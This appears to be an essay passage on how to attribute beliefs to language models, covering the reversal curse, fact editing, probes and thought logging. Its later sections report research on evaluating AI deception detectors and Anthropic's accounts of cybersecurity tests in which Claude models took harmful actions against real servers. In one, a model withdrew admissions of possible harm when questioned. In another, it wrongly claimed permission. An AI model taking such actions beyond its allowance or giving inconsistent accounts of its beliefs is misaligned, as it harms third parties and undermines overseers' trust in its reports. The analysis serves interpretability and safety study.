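A well-known early experiment is about the order in which a model learns a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the model GPT-3 further training on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". There were 30 facts of each type, in 30 paraphrases each. In one set the name always came before the description, and in the other it came after. The researchers then asked questions in both orders:

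| Order in training | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when it has the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the order was reversed, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parents it had named, could identify the child only 33% of the time. Models had difficulty reversing facts they had stored in training, but not facts in the prompt.

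If a model had met this fact only in the form "George Orwell's real name was Eric Blair", it might therefore give Orwell's real name correctly but fail to say who Eric Blair was. This isn't quite Ana's situation. A student of Czech may know that "kniha" means "book" and still fail to produce "kniha" when she needs the word for a book. We would say that she can't recall the word, not that she takes books and *knihy* to be different things.

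Later work found ways to reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a test where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved models' performance on reversed questions by training them on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

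*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also proves why ordinary training fails in a simplified model. One block of the model's weights stores forward facts, and another would have to store the reverse ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the correct answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any wrong answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that the problem extends beyond sentences with "is". A model that learns that A stands in relation R to B should be able to get from B to A by the inverse relation, as "husband of" is the inverse of "wife of".

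Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest an explanation closer to Frege's puzzle. A person who reads about the city that held the 2024 Olympics, and separately about the centre of the French Revolution, connects both with Paris. Wang and Sun conjecture that language models often fail to connect their representations of the same thing in this way, particularly when it is the subject of one sentence and the answer to another.

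To test this, they trained small models on artificial facts in which each person or thing had its own symbol instead of a name. The models saw some facts in both directions and others in only one, and had to supply the missing direction. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure where 1 means the right answer always came first. So this type of model can learn to reverse facts, but it has trouble when it has to get from names to the things they stand for.

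Names can also cause confusion between different people. Let a and b be a model's representations of two people, and α and β the patterns of activity that produce them. If L is the model's error and η the size of a training step, then one step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term corrects a. The second is a correction meant for b, and it affects a to the extent that the two patterns overlap. That overlap depends partly on how similar the names are. In a modified model that could reverse facts, performance fell as more of the people shared a first or last name. This is the opposite of Ana's problem, because the model combines information about two people that it should keep separate.

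A model that answers correctly in both directions may still have stored the two directions separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. Both improved performance on reversed questions, but the models' internal states suggested that they had stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. Similarly, a model that answers correctly about both Orwell and Blair might have one representation of the man or two, and its correct answers don't show which.

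### Does a change under one name carry over to the other?

Researchers can investigate how a model stores a fact more directly by changing the stored fact. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) discusses an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled its activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer continued with "Paris". Then they restored the original activations at different layers to see which activations brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. By adjusting that layer, researchers could make the model place the tower in Rome. Its advice to people who wanted to see the tower was then also to fly to Rome.

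The edit may not have changed a belief about the Eiffel Tower, since Chalmers notes that such changes are fragile. The edited model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and it handled "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately. He concludes that the method doesn't seem to reveal robust representations of concepts and propositions.

"Cheese" and "fromage" are more like "London" and "Londres" than like "Orwell" and "Blair", but the result is still suggestive. If you convince someone who speaks both English and French that cheese is bad for dogs, she won't feed a dog *fromage*. So an edit that affects only one of the words seems to have changed how the model uses that word, and perhaps not what it believes about cheese.

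One could test our imagined model in the same way. Edit it so that it answers that Orwell was born in Wales, then ask where Blair was born. What the results would show is again an inference:

- If the answer about Blair changes too, the two names probably draw on the same stored fact.
- If it stays the same, the model may have two representations of the man, or the edit may have changed only what it outputs after the word "Orwell".

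We could tell these last two explanations apart by asking about "the author of *Animal Farm*" or for directions to his birthplace. If the edit shows up everywhere except in questions about "Blair", two representations are the better explanation. We could also try the edit on two names that the model correctly treats as belonging to one person. If the change doesn't carry over even there, the method is too crude for us to conclude anything about Blair.

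### Reading beliefs from internal states

Chalmers would like researchers to build systems that record what an AI system believes and wants as it works, which he calls thought logging. An entry might give a goal, such as winning a game of chess, or a judgment with a probability attached. He quotes a possible format from the American philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out everything a man called Karl believes from the physical facts about him. Each entry would record how strongly Karl believed something at a given moment, and would identify what he believed with a sentence that expresses it.

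Frege's puzzle affects this format too. If the sentences with "Orwell" and "Blair" express one proposition, as Salmon thinks, then an entry with either sentence records the same belief, and readers can't use the log to predict how the model answers. For the log to be useful, they would also have to treat the choice of sentence as information about how the model represents the man.

Researchers already have some partial methods, such as training a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment with a model that had learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers adds that when researchers changed the activations for a black piece on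 one square to those for a white piece, the model's moves changed to match the new position. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the information.

However, a probe of this kind can't distinguish a belief about Orwell from a belief about Blair. It learns from examples that researchers have labelled as true or false, and whatever is true of Orwell is true of Blair. One could instead label the examples by which name appears in them, but then a successful probe might have detected only the word. Changing the activations would again be more informative. If a change affected the model's answers about Orwell but not those about Blair, we would have evidence of two states that the model uses separately. (Chalmers doesn't apply probes to this case, so the point is an inference.)

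Two other methods get closer to representations of particular things. In one, Feng and colleagues (2024) use one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to match them, which produces entries like *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. But if a story sometimes calls Greg "Mr Hill", the entries could list him as two people.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, which suggests a representation that isn't tied to one name. But the feature also responded to other bridges, and representing a bridge is not the same as believing something about it.

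Chalmers suggests that when the content of a belief depends on the world outside the system, the log could often record narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal state. Instead of "water", an entry might use "the clear liquid around here". For our model, it might use "the man whom these texts call 'Eric Blair'". That would distinguish the model's two beliefs and help to predict its answers, but we couldn't tell that both are about Orwell without knowing who the texts are about.

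### How exact can the content be?

Some questions about what a system believes might have no answer, even if we could observe everything it does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, came to this problem by considering how to test methods for catching AI systems that deceive people. Such a test needs examples of systems saying what they believe to be false, so the tester has to know what they believe. Like Dennett, Smith and his colleagues attribute to a system whatever beliefs help to predict what it does.

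In their example, a man gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. Does he believe he left it on the bed, in the bedroom, or in his coat pocket? Many propositions could describe his belief equally well, and they doubt there is a deeper fact about which one he believes.

There can still be facts about what our model believes. If the choice of name reflects how the model represents the writer, then "it believes Orwell wrote the book" and "it believes Blair wrote the book" lead to different predictions, which we can test. But asking whether the model thinks of Orwell as the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or as the satirist taught in schools may be like asking whether the man's keycard is on the bed. Perhaps we can say only that the model has a way of thinking of the writer that goes with the name "Orwell".

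Smith and colleagues also warn that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals do. In one experiment, they told Google's model Gemini, in its standing instructions, that it was a different model called Qwen. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and when they gave Gemini the role of a secret service agent, it went back to being Gemini almost every time they told it to stop roleplaying. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may really have changed what it believed about itself.

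So it can be a mistake to assume that a model believes the same things in one conversation as in another. If a user mentions that Blair was Orwell's real name, our model may well answer correctly for the rest of that conversation and get it wrong again in the next. Chalmers suggests that when a model's answers vary like this, we could treat it like a person who is in between believing something and not believing it. Such a person might have a belief relative to one context but not to another.

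### Two copies of one model

Gemini's mistake about its identity also raises the question of what "I" stands for when a model uses it. Suppose two copies of a model run at the same time on the same prompt, and each produces "I am being tested". What follows is an inference from the theories of "I" discussed earlier.

The copies have the same weights and prompt, and if the program also makes the same random choices, they have the same activations. Their sentences have the same character, and they share any narrow content they have, just as Ana and her double in a distant region of the universe do. They also share any beliefs stored in the weights, such as one about Orwell.

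But suppose that the first copy is part of a safety test, while the second is talking to an ordinary customer who happens to have typed the same words. Whether they express the same content depends on what "I" picks out:

| What "I" picks out | First copy's sentence | Second copy's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The particular run that produces the sentence | True | False |
| The model, meaning the weights that both copies share | True | True |

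Kaplan's rule that "I" refers to the speaker or writer doesn't settle whether "I" refers to the run or the model, because either could count as the writer. For the sentence "I am being tested", the run is the better choice. If "I" referred to the model, the second copy's sentence would be true because of a test that has nothing to do with its conversation. Any copy could truthfully produce the sentence whenever anyone was testing the model, so the customer would learn nothing useful from it.

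In other sentences, "I" more plausibly refers to the model. "I learned Czech during training" can't be about a run that began a minute ago. Perhaps "I" refers to different things in different sentences, much as "this newspaper" can mean a printed copy or the company that publishes it.

If "I" refers to the run, the copies are like Kaplan's twins, Castor and Pollux, who accept the same sentence but believe different things. "Both copies believe that they are being tested" could be true, but it would mean that each copy believes of itself that it is being tested. It would not follow that they both believe the same proposition.

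The sentence alone also doesn't show that either copy has a belief about itself. For that, Ludwig would require the copy to be able to refer directly to itself in thought. We could at least look for the difference that Perry noticed when he realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack. We could show a copy a transcript of its own conversation, without saying whose it was, and ask whether the model in it was being tested. If the copy answered yes but became cautious only after it had produced "I am being tested", the first-person thought would seem to affect its behaviour in a way that the thought about the model in the transcript did not.

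### Did the model believe that the server was simulated?

Models can be wrong about the things they deal with as well as about themselves. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models acted on real computer systems although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because of a setup error, the models did have internet access. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described three of these incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). Anthropic thought at the time that the models had believed the systems were part of the simulation.

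Anthropic changed its view in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Kripke's disquotational principle could not establish what the models believed, because it applies only to sincere statements and it was unclear whether theirs were sincere.

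We can ask whether a model believed, *of* a real server, that it was simulated. The word "real" is the reporter's, so the model need not have accepted the sentence "This real server is simulated". "Ortcutt" is likewise the reporter's word when someone reports what Ralph believes about the man in the trench coat. We can fairly easily show that the model had beliefs about the server, because the server sent it data and the model responded. Showing that it believed the server was simulated is harder, and the evidence differs from model to model.

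Claude Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. It described what it received as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1%. But when researchers showed the same material piece by piece to separate instances of the model, those instances judged 79% of it to come from real systems. So the model was able to recognise the evidence, but it may not have done so during the incident, because a different context can lead to a different belief. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, but biased reasoning can still lead to a sincere belief. A father may explain away every sign that his son steals and still believe that the boy is honest.

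The model's actions are a bigger problem. Researchers went back to a point just before it took a harmful step and added evidence that the system was real. In 88% of the replays, compared with about 11% before, the model noted in its reasoning that the system might be real, but it took the harmful step about as often as before. If it had been acting because it believed the server was simulated, we would expect doubts about this to make some difference. It gave up the original plan only when it received an explicit message that the server was on the public internet. Perhaps the model had some confidence that it was in a simulation and needed to be nearly certain that the server was real before it would stop. Or perhaps it didn't much matter to the model whether the server was real.

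Its answers to questions did not settle the matter either. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the two answers can't have been an honest report of the model's beliefs. However, if a model's beliefs depend on context as much as Smith and colleagues think, the question might have changed what it believed.

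The researchers also used a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation for 234 of its actions, and for 44 of those, the tool's description suggested that the system was real. But the tool's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak.

An unreleased research model is a better example of the belief in question. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that the internet was a replica. Researchers replayed the incident from a later point, where the model had come across the name of a real company, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning. The model always backed off when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and never did when it stated that the internet was simulated. What the model wrote about its surroundings affected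 what it did, so it is reasonable to say that for much of the incident it believed of real servers that they were simulated.

Claude Opus 4.7 didn't believe this. It came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its task, and took it to be the target. When researchers asked, it said 89% of the time that it was dealing with a real company and 75% of the time that it had permission. Unlike Ana, who takes one man for two, the model took a real company and a fictional one for the same company. "The model believed that the target was real" is a confusing way to report this mistake, because the intended target did not exist. A clearer report is that the model believed, of a certain real company, that it was the target.

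For Mythos 5, the evidence supports only a weaker report, which is that its reasoning usually treated the server as simulated. (These three verdicts are inferences from Anthropic's findings. The company itself says that the research model appeared to believe it was in a simulation, and that Opus 4.7 generally believed it was dealing with real systems and had permission.)

### What a reporter can claim

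Someone reporting a model's beliefs can avoid many of these problems by choosing wording that fits the evidence. The recommendations in this table are inferences from the theories and experiments above.

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "If you ask about 'Eric Blair', the model answers that he didn't write *Animal Farm*." | Only what the model outputs | Its answers to several versions of the question |
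| "Eric Blair is someone who the model believes wrote *Animal Farm*." | Which man the belief is about, and what it attributes to him | Answers or actions that show the belief under *some* name, and a reason to think that this name, as the model uses it, stands for him |
| "The model believes that Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*", where the choice of name matters | Also that the model represents him in a way that goes with the name "Eric Blair" | Stable answers to questions that use this name, and conclusions and actions that fit them |
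| "The model has separate representations of Orwell and Blair." | How the model works inside | Changes to its internal states that affect its answers under one name but not the other |

Philosophers who disagree about the third wording can often agree about the second. Salmon would accept both as true of our imagined model, though even on his view the third suggests something false about how the model represents the man. Frege's followers would reject the third, but they can allow that the model has a belief about him. A reporter who doesn't want to take sides can use the second wording and add which name the model recognises.

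People can judge quite well from someone's actions what that person believes about an object. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, showed 100 people animations of a player moving through a maze to collect a gem. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were in closed boxes. The viewers rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". Their ratings correlated at 0.92 with the ratings from a computer model that inferred the player's goals and beliefs together, but at only 0.19 with the ratings from a model that left out the player's mind.

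If a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, we can infer that she doesn't believe box 1 contains one, no matter how she thinks of the box. But suppose she has seen box 1 from two sides of a wall and takes it for two boxes. She might then walk past it on one side and run to it on the other. We could still infer something about how she thinks of the box from her actions, but only if we knew which side she was on each time.

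The viewers also knew that the player wanted a gem. Smith and colleagues point out that we are much less sure what language models want, if they want anything, so an action that seems to reveal a belief may reveal a goal instead. When Mythos 5 carried on despite signs that a server was real, it may have believed that the server was simulated, or it may have been so intent on finishing the task that it would have carried on anyway. To report the belief, we need evidence that distinguishes these explanations, such as what the model does when it can abandon the task without penalty. When Anthropic gave the research model that option in a replay, the model took it every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone, and 40% of the time within ten turns of wondering whether the internet was real.
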